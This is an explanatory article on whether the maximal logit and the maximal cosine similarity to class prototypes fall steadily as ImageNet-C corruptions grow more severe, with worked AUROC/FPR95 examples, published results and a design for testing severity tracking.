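# Do the maximal logit and cosine similarity to class prototypes track the severity of distribution shift?

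## Confidence scores, corrupted images and the question they raise

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It also outputs numbers that people read as its confidence. Engineers use these numbers to decide which predictions to trust. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, the task of picking out images unlike those a classifier learned from, use them to judge how unfamiliar an image is. That second use assumes that confidence drops when images become less like the training data. An experiment can answer the narrower question of whether a given classifier's confidence drops gradually as the change grows.

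We can make five increasingly blurred copies of a sharp 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a dog by replacing each pixel with an average over a small disk around it. The usual recipe, as the software library yamle reproduces it, uses disk radii of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels. The same classifier then assigns a class and a confidence to each of the six pictures. If confidence dropped a little with every copy, someone who saw only the confidence could estimate how blurred the picture was. But confidence might also hold steady until the dog was unrecognisable and then collapse, or even rise if the blur made the dog resemble another class.

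### From pixels to a confidence score

A classifier network works in two stages. The first, much larger stage turns the image into a feature vector z, a list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, z contains 2,048 numbers. Training shapes these numbers to help tell the classes apart, and nobody assigns a meaning to any one of them.

The second stage is the final linear layer. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight specific to that class, adds up the products and usually adds a constant. The result is the class's logit, an unnormalised score that can be any real number. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, computes 1,000 logits per image and predicts the class with the largest logit.

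Softmax converts logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Raising the first logit from 4 to 6 increases its probability to 98%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) traced much of the overconfidence of neural networks to the fast growth of the exponential, and warned that such classifiers often "fail silently". When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

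The traditional confidence score is the largest softmax probability, and two others take little more computation. The maximal logit is the final layer's largest output before softmax. The maximal prototype cosine doesn't use the final layer. Each class's prototype is the average feature vector of its training images, and this score is the highest cosine similarity between the image's feature vector z and any prototype.

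### Covariate shift and semantic shift

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define the detection problem using two distributions of images. The network learns from images in the first, called the in-distribution. Images from the second are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The detector has to decide which distribution each new image came from.

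*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for OOD detectors, strictly requires that nearly all of the second distribution lie in regions where the first has practically no probability, counting image and label together. A picture of a car meets this requirement if the training set contains only animals. The definition is all-or-nothing, whereas the five blurred dogs differ from the original only by degree.

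New images can differ from the training images in two ways. Under covariate shift, they look different but still show the known classes, as with the blurred dog. Under semantic shift, they show classes that were absent from training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs and then receives an airplane. A good classifier may still label the blurred dog correctly because "dog" is one of its classes, but any label it gives the airplane will be wrong.

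Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurred dog. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) counted every covariate-shifted image as OOD in its tests. Zhang and Yang's suite counts such images as in-distribution, because a blurry dog is still a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a third convention, failure detection, which accepts a covariate-shifted image only if the classifier still labels it correctly. A lower score on the blurred dog is therefore a success under the first convention, a mistake under the second, and a success under the third only if the classifier mislabels the image.

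The right convention seems to depend on the application. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note that most work targets semantic shift, because people generally want a classifier to cope with changes in appearance. They make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a cautious system might reject anything that departs from its training images. The blurred dog and the airplane are both literally OOD for a classifier trained on sharp pictures of cats and dogs, so it is safest to name the kind of shift each time.

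Whether an image is OOD also depends on the model's training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge collections of web images already contain blur and compression artifacts. For a model trained on such a collection, most of the corruptions that researchers have used as OOD tests are no longer OOD.

### The construction of ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard set of progressively corrupted photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it from the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 labelled photographs set aside for testing. They wrote algorithms for 15 types of corruption in four groups and applied each type at five levels of severity, producing 75 corrupted versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images. For convenience,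 severity 0 refers to the clean original.

| Group | Corruption types | Examples of real causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a fast-moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice crystals on a lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging a low-resolution image, lossy file formats |

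Some of the corruptions include randomness because real ones vary even at a fixed intensity. Each foggy image, for example, has its own fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artifacts. They supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning, and asked that nobody train a network on the main fifteen, because doing so would make the network look more robust than it is.

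The corrupted images were made to measure accuracy. For each corruption type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. They divide because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so its error rates under corruption averaged about three quarters of AlexNet's.

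That calculation does not use confidence. A classifier scores well if it still labels the dog correctly, and the benchmark does not specify whether its confidence should fall. The severity levels are settings of image-processing algorithms, and Hendrycks and Dietterich did not present them as distances from the training data. The same level need not be equally hard for two types of corruption, a point that *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) also makes about its own extended suite.

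In later work on OOD detection, Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 of the images at random from the 75 combinations and add them to the in-distribution side of a test, which penalizes a detector for flagging them. Mixing the severities suits their purpose, but readers cannot tell from a single figure for the mixture whether a score moved step by step from severity 1 to severity 5.

The levels are much more informative when kept separate. Each photograph appears in six versions of known order, all with the same scene and label, so a change in the score can only come from the corruption. At severity 5, however, an image can keep its label even when a person could no longer make out the labelled object. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", and *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, leaves out severity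 5 because the damage often obscures the target object.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two metrics are the most widely used in research on OOD detection. Both measure how well a score separates in-distribution images from OOD images, where in-distribution images are expected to score higher.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. FPR95, a false positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the in-distribution images. A lower FPR95 is better.

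Suppose that one of 20 clean images scores 3, nine score 7 and ten score 10, while four OOD images score 2, 4, 6 and 8. All 20 clean images score higher than the OOD image with score 2, 19 score higher than each of those with 4 and 6, and ten score higher than the one with 8. The clean image therefore has the higher score in 68 of the 80 possible clean-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. The highest threshold that accepts 95% of the clean images, or 19 of the 20, is 7. It also accepts one of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%.

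Papers differ over which class counts as positive when computing FPR95. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution images as the positives. The more recent *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same, as does the example above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the percentage of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, the detector must catch all four OOD images to reach 95%. To do so, it must flag every score up to 8, which includes ten of the 20 clean images and gives an FPR95 of 50% instead of 25%. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

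AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when both sets of images receive high confidence. The average top probability on Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise images was 91%, but the AUROC against real digits was 0.90 because the real digits mostly scored even higher.

### What a warning signal would have to do

A camera on a vehicle can lose focus, collect frost or produce noisy images at dusk. Because the images arrive without labels, an operator cannot measure the classifier's accuracy directly. If a confidence score fell steadily as the images got worse, the operator could watch its average, have the lens cleaned after a modest drop and take the system out of service after a large one. With enough labelled test data from similar conditions, the score might even support an estimate of the loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe a related use, in which a driving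 system hands control back to a human when it meets an unusual scene. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system running at night, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to suffer.

The usual evaluation of OOD scores does not test for this ability. It pairs one dataset with another, such as ImageNet with iNaturalist (nature photographs) or Textures (pictures of surfaces). Such pairs can differ in classes, photographic style and origin at once. Zhang and colleagues dropped two popular OOD datasets from their suite because the images contained obvious artifacts that made detection trivial. A high AUROC shows that a score responds to some difference between the datasets, but not which one, or whether a smaller difference would produce a smaller response.

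A score might average 10 on clean images and 6, 7, 5, 7 and 6 at severities 1 to 5. If it varied little from image to image, its AUROC against the clean images would be close to 1 at every level. It would detect corruption very well but would be useless for telling mild corruption from severe. Conversely, a score that falls slightly at each level but varies widely between images would have a mediocre AUROC on single images, yet its average over a day of pictures could still track a camera's condition well.

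An operator also needs to know what kind of shift has occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues against a yes-or-no label because the risks and remedies differ between shifts, even those of the same kind. Noise may call for a denoising filter, while an unknown object may call for a human or a new class, but a drop in a single confidence score doesn't distinguish the two.

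The amount of corruption, the error rate and the distance from the training data are separate quantities, although they often rise together. Suppose a classifier trained on many blurred photographs is given a heavily blurred one. The corruption is severe, but the image resembles the training data, and the classifier may well label it correctly. A confidence score that stayed high on this image would fail as a measure of blur but could still be a good measure of similarity to the training data.

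## Computing the maximal logit and the maximal cosine similarity to class prototypes

Both scores compare an image's feature vector z with one reference vector per class and take the highest value. For the maximal logit, the reference vectors are the final layer's weights, which are available once training ends. For the maximal prototype cosine, they are the class prototypes, which must be computed from the training images. The length of z affects the maximal logit but not the cosine. A corruption may shorten z, change its direction, or both, so it can affect the two scores differently.

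### The two procedures

The maximal logit needs no preparation. One runs the image through the network, reads the logits before softmax and takes the largest:

maximal logit = max_k (w_k·z + b_k)

Here k runs over the classes, w_k is the list of weights for class k, and b_k is that class's constant, or bias. The dot product w_k·z is the sum of the products of matching entries. In most software, computing the maximal logit takes one line of code, provided that the network outputs logits rather than probabilities.

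*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) uses the negative of the largest logit, so that the score is higher for more unusual images. The pytorch-ood library of OOD detectors does the same (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.maxlogit*). Anyone plotting this score against severity should expect it to rise where the maximal logit falls.

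The maximal prototype cosine takes four steps:

1. Run the labelled training images through the finished network and record the feature vector of each.
2. For each class k, average the feature vectors of its images. The average is the prototype μ_k.
3. Run the new image through the network and compute the cosine similarity between its z and every prototype, which is the dot product μ_k·z divided by the product of the two lengths.
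4. Keep the largest value, max_k cos(μ_k, z).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first two steps require only one pass over the training set, which is about 1.3 million images for ImageNet. For ResNet-50, the prototypes are 1,000 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, the same number of values as the final layer's weights. Scoring a new image therefore takes about as much work as computing its logits a second time, and it requires no label.

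### Separating length from direction

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Applied to each logit, this gives

max_k (w_k·z + b_k) = max_k (‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos(w_k, z) + b_k)

The feature norm ‖z‖ is the same for every class, so if the biases are zero, it scales the maximal logit without changing which class has the largest logit. The prototype score, max_k cos(μ_k, z), depends only on the directions of z and the prototypes μ_k, not on their lengths. Doubling every feature therefore doubles a bias-free logit but doesn't change the cosine.

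Suppose the biases are zero and the winning class's weight vector has length 1.5. For a clean photograph, z has length 20 and a cosine of 0.6 with that weight vector. Blurring the photograph shortens z to 14 and lowers the cosine to 0.5.

| Quantity | Clean | Blurred | Blurred ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm ‖w‖ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Feature norm ‖z‖ | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Cosine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
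| Logit | 18 | 10.5 | 0.58 |

The logit falls to 58% of its original value, the product of a norm factor of 0.70 and an angle factor of 0.83. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the shorter vector accounts for about two thirds of the fall and the wider angle for the rest. Dividing up the 7.5 lost points directly works less well, because the split depends on which change comes first. If we shorten z first, shortening accounts for 5.4 points and turning for 2.1. If we turn it first, shortening accounts for 4.5 points and turning for 3.

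If the prototype of this class points in the same direction as its weight vector, the prototype cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.5, reflecting only the change in the direction of z. Other corruptions could change one score but not the other. One that lengthened z from 20 to 24 and lowered the cosine to 0.5 would leave the logit at 18. One that shortened z to 14 without changing its direction would lower the logit to 12.6 and leave the cosine at 0.6.

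In real networks the biases are rarely zero, so one has to subtract b_k from the logit to get the product of the factors. The predicted class may also change as the corruption grows, and ‖w_k‖ changes with it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point to a related weakness of the maximal logit. When an image has similar cosines with several classes, the weight norms and biases influence the score, so an unfamiliar image can score high merely because its predicted class has a long weight vector and a large bias.

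### From softmax probability to the maximal logit

The oldest of these scores is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel tested as a baseline in 2016. Three years later, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that it works better on small problems than on large ones. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look alike. A clear photograph of a dog may produce strong evidence for two similar breeds, and softmax then divides the probability between them. The resulting low confidence reflects uncertainty about the breed, even though the image is ordinary.

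In an invented example with 1,000 classes, the dog photograph produces logits of 12 for two breeds and 0 for every other class, so its largest softmax probability is about 50%. A strange image produces a logit of 6 for one class and −2 for all the others, so its largest probability is about 75%. The strange image therefore appears more familiar than the dog photograph when measured by softmax probability, but less familiar when measured by the maximal logit, which is 6 for the strange image and 12 for the photograph.

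The measurements fit this account. With a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, which has 365 classes of scene photographs, the average AUROC rose from 76.0 for softmax to 85.8 for the maximal logit (in percent, where 50 is chance). With an ImageNet network, it rose from 80 to 87 against Textures, but only from 75 to 77 against LSUN, another collection of scenes. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten fairly distinct classes, it rose from 90.08 to 90.22. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the score as a strong baseline whose advantage had not shown in small experiments, and did not present it as mathematically new. The score also works for networks that assign several labels to one picture, where class probabilities need not sum to 1. Applying a softmax to such a network lowered AUROC by 19.6% on the MS-COCO photographs.

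Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) also arrived at this score in *Open-Set Recognition*, but by a different argument. Open-set recognition is the task of labelling images of known classes and rejecting images of unknown classes, so it deals with semantic shift. Earlier researchers had noticed that images of unknown classes tend to have smaller feature norms. Vaze and colleagues reasoned that the logits retain this information, while softmax normalisation removes much of it.

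In the earlier example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 gave a largest probability of 84%. If z doubles in length and the biases are zero, the logits become 8, 4 and 2 and the probability rises to 98%. Doubling z again raises it to 99.97%. The largest probability therefore increases with the norm of z but soon levels off near 100%, while the maximal logit doubles each time, from 4 to 8 to 16.

Across six tests, Vaze and colleagues raised the average AUROC 15.6 points above the published figures for the softmax baseline. Most of that gain came from training the classifiers better, with longer schedules, more varied image augmentation and label smoothing. With the improved training, softmax averaged 92.8 and the maximal logit 94.6, so switching from softmax to the maximal logit added less than two points.

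### The norm and the cosine as separate scores

If unfamiliar images have small norms, the norm alone should detect them fairly well. Zhang and Xiang (2023) tested this in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by splitting the maximal logit into two scores. MaxCosine is the largest cosine between z and any class's weight vector, and MaxNorm is ‖z‖. They left out the biases and treated all the weight norms as equal, arguing that these norms become nearly identical by the end of training. With these two simplifications, the maximal logit is the product of MaxCosine, MaxNorm and a constant.

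Zhang and Xiang trained a small residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the AUROC over six OOD datasets. MaxCosine scored 81.78, the maximal logit 80.96, softmax 76.21 and MaxNorm 56.93. They concluded that the cosine accounts for most of the maximal logit's ability to detect OOD inputs and that the norm reduces that ability.

On a second network, trained with a loss that puts more weight on difficult images, MaxNorm had an AUROC of 43.85. An AUROC below 50 means that a random OOD image usually had a longer feature vector than a random in-distribution image, the reverse of the pattern Vaze and colleagues relied on. For this network, the softmax score had a higher AUROC (82.06) than the maximal logit (80.18).

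The feature norm can still be useful. When Zhang and Xiang replaced the final layer with one that computes cosines and added a loss that pulls each image's features towards its class mean, MaxNorm rose to 89.85, while MaxCosine reached only 77.40. How useful the norm is evidently depends on how the network was trained, so a shrinking norm may not mean the same thing in two different classifiers.

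Zhang and Xiang's remedy, Decoupling MaxLogit, adds the two scores instead of multiplying them and gives the cosine an adjustable weight. They rescale each score by its total on in-distribution data, then choose the weight by testing on images of pure Gaussian noise. This improved modestly on the maximal logit, from 80.96 to 82.34 on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary network and from 86.60 to 87.28 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They reached 93.16 on ImageNet only by training two special networks and combining the cosine from one with the norm from the other.

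### Class Typical Matching

*Hyperparameter Free Out of Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, 2020) proposed a cosine score that avoided tuning on OOD examples, but its best performance depended on a redesigned output layer. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues wanted a score for pretrained networks. Their method, Class Typical Matching (CTM), accepts an image as in-distribution if its maximal cosine similarity to the class prototypes, max_k cos(μ_k, z), reaches a set threshold. They supported it with experiments and a theoretical argument about how strongly a prototype and a new image influence each other's predictions.

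Their ImageNet comparison used a ResNet-50 and four OOD datasets, iNaturalist, Textures and the scene collections SUN and Places. Softmax averaged an AUROC of 81.99 and an FPR95 of 66.95%. The maximal logit improved these figures to 87.00 and 58.05%. A nearest-neighbour method, which measures the distance from z to individual training images, had a lower AUROC than the maximal logit, 84.59, but a better FPR95, 54.32%. CTM had an FPR95 of about 38.9%, which is 15.43 points lower than the nearest-neighbour method.

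The advantage was less clear on MobileNetV2, a smaller network for phones. CTM again had the lowest average FPR95, 52.82%, but its average AUROC of 84.39 was slightly below the 84.91 of the energy score, a smoothed version of the maximal logit computed as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. CTM's AUROC also varied widely between datasets. It was 96.60 against Textures but only 73.03 against Places, where plain softmax reached 76.27. Prototypes seem very good at detecting close-up surfaces and much weaker on scenes, which may contain objects from ImageNet's classes.

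### Class means or classifier weights

Unlike the maximal logit, CTM discards the norm and uses class means instead of weight vectors. Nguyen and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes in an ablation, an experiment that alters one component at a time. They started with the unmodified network, then computed cosines to the weight vectors, and finally to the class means. The table gives the average AUROC for two network designs.

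| Network and training data | Standard score | Cosine to weights | Cosine to class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.29 | 92.49 | 92.49 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.39 | 79.77 | 86.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.62 | 94.40 | 96.40 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.28 | 75.01 | 89.11 |

Discarding the norm had no consistent effect. On CIFAR-100, it added about two points for the WideResNet but lowered the DenseNet's score by more than five. Replacing the weights with class means had a much larger effect there, adding 7 points for one network and 14 for the other. Most of CTM's success on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from the class means, so a result for cosine similarity to weights can't be assumed to hold for prototypes.

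Cosine similarity to class means sometimes detected unfamiliar images better than the maximal logit but classified images less accurately. When the DenseNet assigned each CIFAR-100 image to the class with the nearest mean, its accuracy fell from 75.08% to 71.66%, so the class with the highest cosine must differ from the class with the highest logit for at least 3% of the images. A plausible reason is that training adjusts the weight vectors to tell classes apart, so they emphasise features on which similar classes differ. A class mean also includes features the class shares with others, which an unfamiliar image may lack.

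Papers that use the mean as the prototype compute it in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues average the raw feature vectors, so images with longer vectors have more influence on the prototype's direction. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) first scale every vector to length 1, so each image counts equally. If two training images have features (8, 0) and (0, 2), the raw mean is (4, 1), which points mostly along the first axis, while the mean of the scaled vectors is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the axes. Scaling the finished prototype to length 1 does not change its cosine similarity to an image's features.

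### Centring the features

In ResNet-50 and many similar networks, the features can't be negative, because the last step before averaging replaces negative values with zero. Vectors without negative entries are never more than 90 degrees apart, so the cosine between an image and a prototype is never below zero, and in practice the values cluster near the top of the range. Gul and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 gave CIFAR-10 images cosines close to 1 with their most similar prototype, while images from other datasets scored about 0.75 to 0.90. A cosine as high as 0.85 may therefore be typical of OOD images.

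Centring spreads the cosine values out. It subtracts the mean m of all the training features from z and from every prototype before taking the cosine. For example, in a network with two features, the overall mean might be (10, 10), the cat prototype (12, 8) and the dog prototype (8, 12). The raw cosine between cat and dog is 0.92, because both vectors consist largely of what all the images share. After centring, the prototypes become (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and their cosine is −1.

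Centring can exaggerate small differences from the mean. An image with features (10.1, 9.9) hardly differs from the average training image, and its raw cosine with the cat prototype is 0.98. After centring, its vector is (0.1, −0.1), which points exactly towards the cat prototype and gives a cosine of 1. If a severe corruption moves the features of every image close to the mean, the centred cosine may depend on the small, unstable differences that remain.

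Centring also affects the comparison between means and weights. In thoroughly trained classifiers, the images of each class tend to cluster tightly around their mean, and the weight vectors tend to line up with the centred class means, a pattern called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measure this alignment and note that the collapse often appears on training images but not on test images. Where the alignment is good, a cosine to weights resembles a cosine to centred prototypes, even though z remains uncentred. CTM's raw prototypes retain the shared component, so part of the apparent difference between using weights and using means may come from centring.

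The split of the logit into norm and angle depends on the origin as well. For any vector m,

w_k·z + b_k = w_k·(z − m) + (b_k + w_k·m)

The logit is the same on both sides, but the length on the right is ‖z − m‖ and the angle is between w_k and z − m. The factors of 0.70 and 0.83 in the worked example hold only when the origin is at zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) addresses the same ambiguity in a different score, based on the angle between a feature vector and its projection onto the boundary between two classes. It places the origin at the mean of the in-distribution features, so shifting all the features together doesn't change the angle.

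### One layer or several

Prototypes can be computed by averaging any layer's output by class, not only that of the penultimate layer, just before the logits. Nguyen and colleagues compared five depths of a DenseNet. Features from before the first main block were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 54 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose to 80.35 after the last block and 89.11 at the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-10, the last two depths had almost the same AUROC, 96.25 and 96.40, and the earlier one had a slightly better FPR95, 16.29% against 18.23%.

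Gul and colleagues combine the last three stages of a convolutional network, with one prototype per class at each stage. An intermediate layer produces a grid of values for each channel, so they average each grid to a single number and scale the resulting vector to length 1. They then compute a new image's maximal cosine similarity to the prototypes at each stage and average the three values. The most similar class may differ from stage to stage. They report 1 minus this average, so a higher score again means a stranger image.

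Using three stages gave a higher AUROC and a lower FPR95 than using the penultimate stage alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Weighting the three stages equally worked better than giving most of the weight to any one of them. Prototypes computed from 5% to 10% of the training images performed well, although on ImageNet the AUROC kept rising until the share reached about 25%.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 87.00 and an FPR95 of 43.02%. LaREx, which estimates how densely the training features fill the space around an image, had a higher AUROC of 88.99 but a slightly worse FPR95. The combined score did poorly when the OOD images resembled the training images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, the combined score reached 67.57, compared with 77.10 for the maximal logit. Gul and colleagues, like Nguyen and colleagues,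 judged layers by how well they separate whole datasets. The best layers for tracking the severity of noise or blur could well be different, since early layers respond to fine texture and later ones to objects.

Comparisons between papers are unreliable even when the papers use the same type of network. Gul and colleagues report an average AUROC of 74.23 for the maximal logit on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, below the 79.04 they found for softmax. With the same type of network and the same four OOD datasets, Nguyen and colleagues report 87.00 for the maximal logit, and Zhang and Xiang report 86.60. Different trained weights or image preparation might explain the gap of nearly 13 points, which is larger than most of the differences between scores within any one of these papers. To compare the maximal logit with the prototype cosine, one should compute both from the same network in the same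 run.

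## Designing a test of whether a score follows corruption severity

Running one network on the clean ImageNet validation images and all their corrupted copies gives a maximal logit and a maximal prototype cosine for every version of every image. Whether these scores "track severity" depends on which of three meanings the phrase has.

The weakest claim is that, for a given corruption, the mean score falls at each level from 0 to 5. Someone who watches a camera's daily average needs only this claim. A stronger claim is that a single image's score indicates roughly how badly that image is corrupted, which matters to someone who rejects individual images. The strongest claim is that equal scores mean equal amounts of shift, whether the cause is fog or noise and whichever network computed the score. Using a single alarm threshold for every kind of corruption depends on this last claim.

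| Claim | Statistics that test it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The average score falls with each level | Mean score per level, plotted separately for each corruption type; mean difference between versions of the same photograph | A curve that flattens or rises |
| One image's score reveals its level | AUROC of clean images against each level and between neighbouring levels; rank correlation over single images | AUROC near 0.5 between neighbouring levels |
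| Equal scores mean equal shift | Spread of an independent measure of damage among conditions with the same mean score | Similar scores but very different damage |

### Falling averages and overlapping images

Suppose a score has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 at every level, and its mean falls from 18 on clean images to 10 at severity 5. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.07. For a level with mean m,

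AUROC = Φ((18 − m) / 7.07)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Severity | Mean score | AUROC against clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.87 |

The average score falls at every step in severity, so the weakest claim holds. But a single image's score is a poor guide to its severity. If all six versions are equally common and an image scores 14, the probability that it comes from severity 3 is 19%, barely above the 17% one would assign without the score, and the probability that it is clean is 14%. At the highest severities, the AUROC against clean images reaches 0.87, but the AUROC between severities 4 and 5 is only 0.61.

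Averaging removes most of this overlap. The mean score of 400 independent images has a standard error of 0.25, so the one-point drop at severity 1 is four standard errors. This assumes the 400 images show the same mix of scenes as the clean ones. The average score may change without any corruption if the camera moves from a street to a forest.

Researchers can also remove the differences between scenes by comparing each photograph with its own clean version. If the clean and severity-1 scores of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.2 instead of 7.07. The score then falls for 67% of photographs, whereas a random severity-1 image scores lower than a random clean one only 56% of the time. Paired differences therefore reveal small effects well, but they are of little use for predicting how the score will perform in deployment, where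 the clean version isn't available.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the severity levels and the scores, so it suits levels whose numerical spacing has no meaning. It is −1 whenever the mean score falls at every step, even if it falls only from 18 to 17.5 over five levels, so the size of the fall has to be reported too. The correlation also depends on whether it is calculated from averages or single images. In the example, the ordinary correlation between severity and score is −0.99 across the six averages and −0.48 across single images. Both figures are correct, but reporting only −0.99 could lead readers to overestimate how well one image's score indicates severity.

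AUROC should likewise compare clean images with each severity level separately. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) did this for measurements from a network's successive layers.

### What a severity level measures

Severity is an ordinal scale, so level 4 is harsher than level 3, but the scale doesn't define by how much. The same level also does different amounts of damage depending on the corruption. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, AlexNet's error rate was 43.5% on clean images and, averaged over the five levels, 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. Impulse noise therefore added nearly four times as many errors as brightness.

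Even similar corruptions can start to reduce accuracy at different severities. *SwordBench* tests CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions, on ten ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy drops visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise. A score that stayed flat up to severity 3 under shot noise could therefore be closely tracking the damage to the classifier.

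Researchers who invent new corruptions have to decide what each level should mean. For *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, a team at the University of Mannheim combined four ImageNet-C corruptions with six simulated sensor faults, such as dead pixels and missing scan lines. To set the levels of the faults, they used two measures of similarity between a clean image and its corrupted copy. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between corresponding pixels:

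PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE)

Here R is the full range of pixel values. A higher PSNR means the images are more similar. A PSNR of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 10% of R. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

The Mannheim team measured both on 500 ImageNet images before running any classifier. They adjusted the faults so that similarity to the clean images fell with each severity level, from a PSNR near 25 at severity 1 to roughly 12 to 14 at severity 5. They took this range from the ImageNet-C corruptions. The table shows six of the ten fault types, with the accuracy of one of the team's classifiers, which labelled 70% of clean images correctly.

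| Corruption | PSNR at severity 1 | PSNR at severity 5 | SSIM at severity 5 | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 24.5 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Motion blur | 23.7 | 18.0 | 0.47 | 14% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 24.9 | 11.4 | 0.14 | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 29.0 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Fog | 14.4 | 12.2 | 0.47 | 28% |
| Patch masking | 24.6 | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47% |

The harshest JPEG compression was slightly milder by PSNR than the mildest Gaussian noise, but the classifier labeled only 24% of the compressed images correctly, compared with 54% of the noisy ones. Calibration did not make the six sensor faults equally hard for the classifier either. At severity 5 their PSNRs lay between 11.4 and 12.8, yet accuracy ranged from 18% under salt-and-pepper noise to 47% under patch masking, which covers 30% of the picture with one block and leaves the rest intact.

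The steps within a corruption are uneven as well. Under fog, PSNR fell by 0.9 decibels between severities 1 and 2 but by only 0.1 between severities 3 and 4. In the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, motion blur had the same PSNR, SSIM and accuracy at severities 3 and 4, to the reported precision. A score that stayed the same between those two levels would be correct, but a test that requires a decline at every step might count it as a failure.

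### Other measures of shift size

Because the level numbers are only settings, a test needs at least one other measure of how large the shift is. An operator is likely to care most about the loss of accuracy, but measuring it requires labels, and the result depends on the classifier. Once a network does no better than guessing, further corruption cannot reduce its accuracy, so the Mannheim team kept accuracy above chance even at their harshest levels.

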